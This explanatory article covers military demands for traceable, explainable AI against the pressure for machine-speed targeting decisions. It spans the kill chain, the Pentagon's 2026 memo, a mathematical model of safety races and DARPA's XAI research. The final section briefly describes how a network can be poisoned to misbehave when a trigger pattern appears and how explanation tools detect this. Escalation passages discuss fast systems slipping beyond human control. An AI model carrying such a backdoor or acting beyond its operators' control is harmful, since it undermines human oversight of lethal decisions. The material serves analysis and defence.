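# Military demands for traceable AI and the pressure for machine-speed decisions

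## Explanation, traceability and time in decisions to use force

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for targets, recommend which to strike, steer missiles and aircraft and, in some weapons, choose what to attack. Since 2020 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, called the Department of War in official papers of 2026) has held its AI to ethical principles that also appear in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). One principle is that AI be traceable, meaning that the relevant personnel should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods, data and design. Another is that it be governable, meaning that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people can disengage or deactivate it. An explanation is narrower than either, since it is information for a user about why a system produced a particular output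 or how it will behave.

The speed argument is that rivals with faster, opaque systems will force militaries to give up explanation to keep pace. A system is opaque if its users cannot account for its individual outputs from its inner workings, even if they know its test record. Air-defence crews, the engineers of AI fighter pilots and the targeting staffs of the 2026 campaign against Iran have all worked under time pressure, so their cases can be used to test the argument.

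### The steps of a targeting decision

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a vehicle that might be a missile launcher, on a road near a town. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides what follows into six steps that officers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

The camera's detection is the find step. To fix the vehicle, staff turn more sensors on it, confirm what and where it is, and estimate how long it will stay open to attack. That estimate determines how much time they have for the remaining steps. They then track the vehicle continuously. If it drives under a bridge and they lose it, they may have to fix or even find it again.

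The target step is largely about permission. Staff check whether the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot) and the list of things it must not strike allow an attack on the launcher. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose a suitable weapon and obtain approval. In the engage step, they confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to a crew, who must receive and understand it. In the assess step, staff look at the site again and decide whether to recommend a second attack.

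Approval can be the longest step because it has so many requirements to satisfy. Its length depends largely on whether the target was expected. For planned strikes, staff work 72 to 96 hours ahead on a daily order that tasks the aircraft, and they usually have five such orders at various stages at once. A launcher that appears unexpectedly goes through the same steps, but they may all have to be completed in minutes. Staff save time by running steps in parallel and by setting priorities before any target appears. If the aircraft that spots the launcher also carries a missile, finding and fixing nearly merge, and approval may not need lengthy coordination. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that this compression adds risk, and tells commanders to weigh friendly fire and harm to civilians against the risk of missing the target.

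AI is used mainly at the start of the targeting chain, where sensors produce more data than people can look at. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, described AI speeding up the "find and fix" work that comes before anyone authorises a strike. AI is also moving further along the chain. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a tool that uses AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026. Under the unpublished doctrine, as reported, AI could start some steps itself while a person supervises, whereas the earlier rules had a person start each one. It is unclear which steps these are, and a defence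 official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

Opacity matters most at approval, when the officer who has to clear the strike on the launcher must decide how far to trust a label that a machine attached earlier in the chain.

### Understanding before use, at the moment of decision, and after the event

Testing is the main way to understand a system before use. Engineers show the recognition software thousands of pictures of launchers, fuel lorries and decoys in dust, rain and darkness. They count its mistakes and teach crews where it fails. For weapons with autonomous functions, the Department of Defense requires tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and training in the system's limits. This work takes time during development but does not delay a crew that encounters a launcher in combat. Any later change to the software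 requires more testing.

An explanation at the moment of decision might be an on-screen note beside the launcher's picture, listing the features that led to the label (the long tube and the raised cradle), the next most likely label (a fuel lorry), and the features that counted against it. Brookings (2024), in a glossary for an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on military AI, sets a similar standard. It defines an explainable system as one that supplies evidence or reasons that users can understand and that reflect how the system reached its output, for example which alternatives it considered and why it did not propose them. The operator has to read and think about the note while the launcher may be driving away. The interface that the Department of Defense requires must show trained operators the system's status, what it will do, what they must do, and how to switch functions on and off,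 but an operator could know all of this without knowing why the software picked this vehicle.

Now suppose the vehicle turns out to have been a fuel lorry. If the software kept the image, its own version number, the score it gave, the time and the name of the approving officer, investigators can work out whether the camera, the software or the officer went wrong, and engineers can test a repair. The record comes too late to help the people in the lorry. A computer can write such a record almost instantly. The main burden is storage and design, because engineers have to decide in advance what to keep and how to get it off a missile that will destroy itself.

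Explaining a decision as it is made is the only one of these requirements that necessarily takes time during combat. The need to decide within seconds is therefore no reason to cut back on testing or record-keeping. A race to field new weapons first could reduce the months available for testing, but that pressure is separate from the speed of combat.

### Reaction time and volume

People who say there is no time to check a machine may be referring to reaction time (the seconds or minutes available for one decision) or to volume (the number of decisions to make in a given period).

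If a ship's crew detects a missile thirty seconds before impact, ten more officers would not give them more time to respond, and would use some of the thirty seconds talking to each other. Extra staff do help when the pressure comes from the number of targets to check. Checking 5,000 possible targets in a day at ten minutes each takes about 830 hours, which a little over a hundred people can do in eight-hour shifts. With twice the staff, each check can take twenty minutes.

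According to GZERO Media's account, Manson says the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterward.

Long before this software, commanders had more targeting work and information than their staffs could handle, and they treated this as a staffing problem. After the 2011 air campaign over Libya, Major General Margaret Woodward credited a supporting organisation, the Air Force Targeting Center, with developing about three-quarters of the targets. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts.

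Software can do the work of missing staff. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. A force can assign the freed staff to checking, or send them elsewhere and strike more targets. Manson worries that the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify is eroding. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026. Insofar as the problem is volume, more checkers or fewer targets would relieve it. Commanders would also have to delegate the power to approve, because if many analysts wait for one person's signature, the delay only moves from checking to approval.

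The Pentagon's directive refers to "time-critical or saturation attacks" that some air defences face. A large salvo of missiles can be both, with too little time to deal with each missile and too many arriving at once. Extra crews then help only if they are already at their own consoles, each assigned part of the sky, and even then they don't add time to deal with any one missile.

### Why a trained neural network is hard to explain

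Software that recognises objects in pictures is now usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The network receives the picture as a few numbers for each pixel. Its first layer multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. After many layers, the network gives a score for each possible label, such as 0.93 for a launcher and 0.05 for a fuel lorry. People don't write the weights themselves. Instead, a training program feeds the network pictures with known labels, measures how wrong its scores are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Brookings says the program may repeat this hundreds of thousands of times.

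The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s incorporated what Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call expert systems, programs that apply rules written by people. When such a program flags an aircraft, an engineer can look for the rule that applied, for example that the aircraft was fast, descending and sending no friendly identification signal. The neural network has millions of weights instead. An engineer can inspect all of them and reproduce every multiplication behind the 0.93, but still not know whether the tube, the shadow or the road made the difference, because each weight affects the scores of many different pictures and there is seldom one that stands for "tube". The network therefore contains no reason in a form that an officer could evaluate.

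A good test record does not fill that gap. Suppose the network correctly classifies about 97 in every 100 launchers and about 97 in every 100 other vehicles. That is a fair reason to use it, but the officer still does not know whether it is wrong about the picture on the screen. The record also holds only for conditions like those of the test. If all the launchers in the training and test pictures stood on sand, the network may have learned to look for sand, and the test would not reveal it. When launchers are rare, most flags can be wrong. Among 1,000 vehicles of which 10 are launchers, this network would flag nearly all of the 10 and about 30 of the other 990, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

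An explanation that pointed to the sand could save the officer from this mistake, but it would not show how often the system errs. A user who has to rely on the software a thousand times needs to know its error rate more than the reason for any single result.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and "the loop"

The Pentagon classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track the target, time the shot and home in by itself, and many fire-and-forget missiles are semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is still autonomous if a person watches it and can override it, in which case it is called operator-supervised. These definitions date from 2023, and a presidential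 memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive that contains them.

Academic writers more often talk of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the first phrase roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. A weapon with a human in the loop doesn't fire until that person decides it should, while one with a human on the loop fires unless the person stops it in time. An operator on the loop who has five seconds to step in, but needs ten to understand what the weapon is doing, has no real veto.

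Orders on how a weapon is used can determine whether it counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole attack by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. That puts the operator in the loop and makes the drone semi-autonomous in use.

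Decision-support systems such as Maven find, rank or recommend targets or actions for a person to approve, but do not fire weapons themselves. The Pentagon's directive covers only weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the distinction between weapons and decision support is out of date, and that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. The person who approves the software's recommendations may be in the loop in name only. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is hard to resist when the list of recommendations is long and the software is usually right.

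Autonomy and opacity are separate properties, and a military system can have one without the other. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters without an operator, which arguably makes it autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Its attacks are still easy to explain, because it dives at a transmitter when it detects a radar signal. A decision-support system that runs on neural networks does not fire weapons, but the officer who approves its targets may not know how it selected them.

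## The argument that faster opaque rivals will force the trade

### From Boyd's loop to hyperwar

The speed argument goes back to Colonel John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who described combat as a contest between two sides going through the same cycle of observe, orient, decide and act, which officers call the OODA loop. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, picks a manoeuvre and flies it, while the enemy pilot does the same. Whoever finishes first changes the situation, so the slower pilot is responding to one that no longer exists. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, give the usual military lesson that the advantage goes to the side that completes the steps "more skillfully and rapidly" than its adversary.

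Later versions of the argument tend to emphasise speed and leave out skill. Boyd put great weight on orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they have seen. Price (2023), drawing on a 1987 briefing by Boyd, points out that doubt and uncertainty slow an opponent's orientation, so a force can gain by confusing the enemy as well as by acting faster. Johnson (2022) uses Boyd's emphasis on orientation to criticise plans to automate the loop. An officer who acts at once on a label that nobody can interpret has arguably skipped orientation, and may end up confused instead of the enemy.

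In March 2016 Chen Hanghui, of an army command college in Nanjing, predicted that combat would keep accelerating until it reached a "singularity", where the human brain can no longer follow the battlefield and has to give most decisions to machines. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, explains that commanders would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping final authority without taking part in each decision. She attributes the prediction to "certain PLA thinkers" (the PLA is China's People's Liberation Army), but her notes on the singularity lead only to Chen's article, which is thin evidence for what China will do.

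Some of these ideas came from the United States. Kania found Chinese writers using Boyd's loop and adapting American concepts of human–machine teams. They had also closely studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s project in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to build software to generate and evaluate options for commanders in battle. Americans who cite such writing as evidence of a rival's plans are therefore partly citing American ideas.

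John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, made a similar prediction in *On Hyperwar* (2017). The American Security Project quotes their definition of hyperwar as a conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the loop. In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they argued that the benefits of a tighter decision loop are too large to ignore. They expected the acceleration to come in almost equal parts from AI that analyses intelligence and AI that supports commanders' decisions, so autonomous weapons were only part of the change. Elsewhere they describe people giving broad instructions while machines make thousands of decisions without further input. Both men had a commercial interest in this prediction, since Husain ran SparkCognition, an AI company, and Allen sat on its board.

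Even so, they did not conclude that armed forces must give up explanation. In a December 2021 talk, they called for safer and more explainable AI as a way to keep the competitive edge, according to a summary published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University.

### The AI strategy memorandum of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) issued orders based on the argument for speed. In a six-page memorandum dated 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wrote that they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the match between what a system does and what people intend it to do. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk.

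Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The "blockers" Hegseth wants to eliminate include obstacles in data sharing, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing, is department policy and not a statute, so the board can apparently waive it, although Hegseth did not mention the directive.

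Hegseth also started seven projects, each required to give a first demonstration within six months. Agent Network develops AI agents for uses from campaign planning to executing the kill chain. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth wanted models free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

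The memorandum has a classified annex, but in the public text Hegseth does not mention explanation or traceability. The pressure for speed mainly reduces the time available to understand a model before it is used. If a supplier releases a new model every few months and the Pentagon has 30 days to deploy each one, testers have weeks to find out where it fails, and must start again with the next release.

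The demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept all lawful uses, and the company refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon argued that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply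 Chain Risk'*). In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for refusing (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In a separate and narrower case, a Washington appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it. The dispute is about who may set limits on a model's use, not how fast the model works or whether anyone can explain it.

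### The premises

Written out in full, the speed argument has five premises:

1. The side that acts faster wins the engagement.
2. Human understanding costs time.
3. Opaque systems perform better than systems that people can explain.
4. Rivals will field the opaque systems.
5. A force that does not match them will lose.

If all of these are true, a force that requires explanations from its AI will lose to one that does not, and every force that wants to survive will drop the requirement.

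Speed decides some engagements. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre compares the advantage to a gunslinger's and expects militaries to automate wherever shooting a split second sooner makes survival much more likely. A crew with a missile thirty seconds away is in that position. But a split second matters little to staff planning a strike three days ahead, and if software labels an image faster, the label may only wait longer for the daily order.

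Explanations slow combat decisions only when someone has to take them in before acting. A neural network labels a picture in a fraction of a second whether or not a note on its reasons appears beside the label, but an officer may need ten seconds or ten minutes to read the note. To save that time, a force has to remove the officer from the approval step, which it can do even with a system as easy to explain as the Harpy drone.

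So speed alone is no reason to prefer an opaque system. The argument also depends on the claim that opaque systems perform better, which DARPA examined in its research on explainable AI. If an explainable system recognises launchers just as well, a force can automate it without losing speed or accuracy.

Predictions like Chen's cannot settle whether rivals will field opaque systems; that requires evidence of what China and Russia have built. Even if they do field them, a defender has options besides an equally fast and opaque system. Scharre himself expects AI-assisted sensors to make camouflage, deception and decoys more valuable. For example, an inflatable launcher that makes no decisions can defeat a fast system by drawing its missile.

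The premises also have to be true of the same engagement, and an example that supports one often doesn't support another. A missile approaching a ship leaves almost no time to decide, but rules that an engineer can read may be enough to recognise a radar track that is fast, descending and headed for the ship. A launcher among lorries on a road near a town is much harder to recognise, which makes it the best case for using a neural network, but the staff may have minutes or hours to decide. The argument is strongest when a target is hard to recognise and there are only seconds to recognise it.

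### A model of the race

Rivals can push each other into taking risks that both would rather avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this. The model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but the paper suggests it could also apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as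 bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on differences in capability and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so the task is to find a safety level s that all of them would choose and none would want to leave. Each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. One team might then consider cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

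The cut raises the team's score by ε, which changes the outcome only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. For a team with capability x, the best of the n − 1 rivals has probability density (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹ at x. Averaging this over x from 0 to μ gives 1/μ for any number of teams, so the cut turns a loss into a win with probability ε/μ. The winner's system works with probability s whichever team wins, so winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × se/μ.

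On the other side, the team's system is now more likely to fail in the races that it would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. No team wants to move when gain and loss are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(ne).

A team gains by cutting precautions if it is above this level and by adding them if it is below. If μ is at least ne, the formula gives 1 or more, and the teams take complete precautions. Armstrong and colleagues give this solution, and the probability of disaster is 1 − s.

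| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Safety (s) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row of the table, the cuts don't improve either team's chance of winning, which is one in two, the same as if both had taken complete precautions. But they reduce each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25. Neither team can reach the higher payoff alone, because a team that takes full precautions while the other keeps its precaution level at 0.5 wins only one race in eight.

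If the two teams in the first row learn their own capabilities, or everybody's, the probability of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. When capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and sets its safety according to its lead over the runner-up, divided by e, so a bigger lead means more safety. Hegseth wrote in January that the United States must "build on its lead" in military AI. If it has one, the Pentagon can take more care, in this version of the model, than a country level with its rivals.

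### Where weapons differ from the model

In the model, safety is the probability that the winner's system does not cause a disaster. Explanation, testing and an off switch may all contribute to that, but the model does not distinguish between them. Its score, c − s, treats every precaution as a handicap, and this is where the model fits weapons worst. In practice, a precaution can improve a weapon. If a team tests its software on launchers parked on grass and discovers that the network had learned to look for sand, it can fix the problem and end up with a better weapon.

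The model's result depends heavily on this. Suppose each unit of care lowers the score by only k units, so the score is c − ks. Cutting care by ε then raises the team's score by only kε, and the same derivation gives s = μ/(kne). For two fully hostile teams with μ = 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 1. If care doesn't lower the score, or improves it, the race gives teams no reason to cut it. Testing takes months, so k is probably above zero for most systems, but it must be very small for records that a computer writes in an instant.

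The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone. A failing weapon often harms its own side first, because its crew stand next to it, friendly aircraft fly over it and commanders rely on it. If e = 1 again and a team whose own system fails loses an extra h, winning is worth s − h(1 − s), and cutting safety by ε lowers the team's expected payoff by (1 + h)ε in the races it would have won anyway. Safety then settles at μ/n + h/(1 + h), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and μ = 1, an h of 0.25 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.7, and an h of 1 raises it to 1. Neither variation is in the paper, but both follow from its reasoning and weaken the incentive to skimp on safety.

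But some failures hurt neither competitor. If the software mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher, the people in the lorry die, and the force that fired loses little more than a missile. The payoffs above leave out those deaths. A force that responds only to its own losses will try to avoid hitting its own aircraft but may take too little care to avoid hitting civilians. The original model could therefore be too optimistic when applied to target recognition, unless law or politics penalises a force for such mistakes.

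A race with a single finish line is also a poor model of military competition. Armed forces field one version, see whether it works, and replace it, so a rival who was ahead in spring may be behind by autumn. Rivals can negotiate too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims could lower enmity or let rivals leave the equilibrium altogether. The last row of the table shows how much a fall in enmity can achieve.

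### Escalation between fast systems

If the speed argument is right and both sides field systems that act within seconds, neither side can test beforehand how those systems will interact. The German researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer raised this problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Each side can test its own control software, but neither will give it to the enemy for joint testing. If one system mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, the other will respond to real fire, and the exchange may be well under way before anyone understands how it began.

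Scharre extends the worry from skirmishes to whole wars, in which people might still choose whether to start the conflict but lose the ability to control its escalation or end it when they want. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz worries about the crisis before the fighting, when a government that expects to lose quickly has a reason to strike early.

In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson imagines such a crisis in the Western Pacific. An AI system combines satellite images, radar returns and radio emissions near a contested strait and raises an alert that a fleet may be preparing to deploy missiles. Other software moves missile defences and generates options for a pre-emptive strike. Within minutes political leaders have a briefing with confidence scores and recommended responses, though nobody is certain what the fleet is doing. They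 may lose the advantage if they wait, or start a war over a mistake if they act. An explanation would help them a good deal, because a confidence score of 0.9 does not show whether the alert rests on missile movements or on unusual radio traffic.

Supporters of speed have several replies. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, accepts that combat moves too fast for unaided human thought, but would keep people in the loop for decisions that commit a country to something, and on the loop where machines need to take the initiative. Authority would shift between the two as the tempo and the risk of escalation changed. This would help with the decision to bomb an airfield, but less when two groups of drones collide over a strait, because a few seconds of fire that nobody had marked as important may commit the country.

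Another reply is that the danger is distant, and Scharre partly agrees. He thinks a battlefield beyond human control is unlikely in the near or medium term and expects any such shift to take decades. But the same timetable applies to the singularity that is supposed to make human decisions impossible, so if the danger is decades away, much of the pressure for machine-speed decisions is too.

The hardest reply to answer is that one side cannot remove the risk by slowing down. If enemy missiles arrive in thirty seconds, a defence that takes longer to respond will fail. This is a good argument for fast defences, but it does not extend easily to fast attacks, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike. And since one side cannot remove the risk alone, both have to solve the problem of escalation together. Watson wants forces to regulate their own tempo, and argues that deterrence requires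 adversaries to understand who decides, how they decide, and who has the authority to escalate. A government that cannot explain its own system's actions will find it hard to tell a worried enemy that the latest one was an error.

### Accidents in the pursuit of superiority

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a broader objection in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted that the United States had reasons to seek technological superiority, but denied that superiority equals security, since it can deter attacks but not accidents. Complex, opaque and novel systems that interact with each other will produce accidents, unexpected effects and openings for sabotage, some of which the systems' builders will be unable to control.

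Hegseth seems to answer this in his sentence about imperfect alignment, where he grants that there is a risk and asserts that being slow is worse. He may well be right about some systems. If a ship has no defence against a salvo, even an unreliable interceptor could be better than none. If an office assistant that drafts supply requests makes an occasional error, somebody loses an hour. But the balance depends on what the system does and how often it fails, and Hegseth applied one answer to all seven of his projects, from Agent Network's work on the kill chain to a chatbot service for three million employees. His faith in "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning" suits the chatbot much better than a weapon, because people may die when a weapon fails in the field.

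Danzig's position also has a difficulty, because a country that holds back is still exposed to its rivals' accidents and may have less experience handling them. Restraint by one side reduces the number of dangerous systems but does not remove the danger, which is why Danzig wanted planning for accidents to include opponents as well as allies.

### Adopting quickly and deciding quickly

In the January memorandum, Hegseth told the Department of War to treat "cycle time and adoption rates" as decisive variables of the AI era, and to measure and report every project's deployment speed and operational cycle time each month. These are different kinds of speed. Adoption speed is the time from a model's release to its use by soldiers, which takes weeks or years. Decision speed is the time from a detection to a shot, which may be seconds. A staff could receive a new model within 30 days and still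 spend an hour checking every target it recommends, while an air-defence crew using ten-year-old software might have fifteen seconds to decide. Only fast adoption cuts into testing, so the need to respond quickly to incoming missiles does not justify a shorter test programme.

A defender of the memorandum could answer that the two kinds of speed are connected. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which is recognisably Boyd's idea on a longer timescale. The force observes how the enemy has changed its decoys, retrains the software, deploys it and repeats the cycle. If each cycle took two years, the software would be trained on outdated decoys. That is a serious reason to shorten testing. But the cycle runs in days or weeks, which is enough time for engineers to examine the failures, investigators to read the records and somebody to explain to the crews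 what the new version does differently.

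## DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA's 2016 call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain. From May 2017, the agency paid researchers for four years to reduce that tension and to find out whether explanations help the people who receive them.

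### The analyst and the operator

DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One is an intelligence analyst whose software picks out suspicious activity from masses of video, images and text. Some of the picks are false alarms, and the software may become less accurate as the world changes. The analyst has to decide which picks to investigate and which to cite as evidence in a report, then defend the report. A score of 0.93 from the software does little to explain to a commander why a vehicle near a town is a missile launcher. The other user is an operator who tests a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and must decide which missions to give it, including some its designers never planned for.

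Neither of them has to decide within seconds. In his slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, program manager David Gunning (2016) showed the operator studying explanations in an after-action review and then choosing which future tasks to delegate. So the program was mostly about understanding a system before its next use and analysis that can take minutes or hours. It is relevant to the speed argument mainly because of the claim about performance.

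### The chart and the three strategies

Gunning's slides contain a now well-known chart that plots AI methods by accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks are at the accurate but hard-to-explain end, and decision trees, which sort cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, are at the explainable but less accurate end. Other methods lie on a slope between them. Neither axis has numbers, and Gunning marked the explainability scale "notional". The chart showed a tradeoff that DARPA expected but nobody had measured.

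DARPA funded three strategies for making AI both more accurate and more explainable. The first, deep explanation, keeps the neural network and adds a part that produces reasons. Gunning's program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), gives the example of a bird photograph. One network turns the photograph into a set of numbers and picks the label "downy woodpecker". A second network, trained on sentences people wrote about birds, uses those numbers and the label to produce a sentence word by word. The sentence gives as reasons that the bird is black and white and has a red spot on its crown. This is easy to read, but because the second network has learned what people write about woodpeckers, it might mention the red spot even if the first network had relied on the tree bark. Another team tried to avoid this by matching units inside the network to concepts such as wheels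 and handlebars, so that a user could trace the label "bicycle" to the parts of the network that respond to them.

The second strategy is to use models that people can interpret directly. DARPA's call cites a method by Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) that produces short lists of rules. They used it to predict strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A doctor reads down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. A patient over 60 who is paralysed on one side has a risk of about 59%. Otherwise, a patient with a disorder of the brain's blood vessels has a risk of about 48%. If neither rule fits, a patient who has had a brief, temporary stroke has a risk of about 24%. A few more rules cover everyone else. The list is the whole model, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does.

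Model induction, the third strategy, treats a finished model as a sealed box and experiments on it. Suppose a network gives a vehicle's picture a score of 0.93 for "launcher". A program covers one part of the picture at a time and runs the network again:

| Part covered | Score for "launcher" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | |
| Tube | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Cradle | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Sand | 0.20 | 0.73 |

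These results fit a formula: score = 0.09 + 0.08 × tube + 0.03 × cradle + 0.73 × sand, where each word equals 1 if that part is visible and 0 if it is covered. Evidently the network has learned to rely mainly on sand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published a method of this kind, LIME, in 2016. It covers many random combinations of parts and finds the formula that best fits the scores. They tried it on a network deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students who saw the network's predictions, 10 trusted it at first, and only 3 did after seeing the explanations.

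However, the formula only approximates the network, and only for pictures much like this one. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), this approach works with whichever AI technique currently performs best, but the explanation always differs from how the system really operates.

### Teams and measures

DARPA chose 11 teams of developers. Five worked on the analyst's problem, three on the operator's and three on both. Gunning had told bidders to expect $800,000 to $2 million a year for each team, which would total $35 million to $88 million for all 11 over four years. The teams mostly used civilian stand-ins for military tasks, such as cooking videos, questions about photographs, driving simulators and the strategy game StarCraft II.

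A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha describe the team's model of a successful explanation in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). The explanation should improve the user's mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves, and so help the user do the task better. Over time, the user's initial trust or mistrust should give way to appropriate trust, which means relying on the system when it is likely to be right and doubting it when it is not.

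Researchers can test each of these links separately. They ask users whether an explanation was clear and useful, have them predict what the system will do in a new case, measure how often users get the task right, and check whether users accept good advice and reject bad advice. Users can find an explanation clear and useful but still misjudge which advice to accept.

The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the program, asked for four conditions in each experiment. Users worked with full explanations, with partial explanations, with the same system but no explanations, and with a leading system that could not be explained. Comparing the first and third conditions shows whether explanations help. Comparing the first and fourth shows what users give up by choosing an explainable system. This second comparison matters most for the speed argument.

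### Results of the user studies

About 12,700 people had taken part in the experiments by July 2021, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a briefing Matt Turek gave as the program ended. Some 10,800 of them did the task without a researcher guiding them, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900.

Users preferred AI decisions that came with explanations to decisions alone. The explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for help to matter. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases. But the mental effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse. This is a problem for armed forces, because operators in combat are likely to have little attention to spare when a hard and unusual case arises.

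In one experiment, radiologists checked chest scans for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. For each scan, a system from Rutgers University showed similar images from its training data to explain its label. The radiologists could predict the system's answer better than they could identify a collapsed lung. They had learned how the system behaved, which helps them decide when to rely on it.

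Explanations also helped people inspect software before anyone relied on it. An attacker can "poison" a network during training so that it works normally until a chosen pattern, such as a coloured patch, appears in a picture. A person using an explanation tool from Carnegie Mellon University could find and test likely trigger patterns, and did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020 did on their own.

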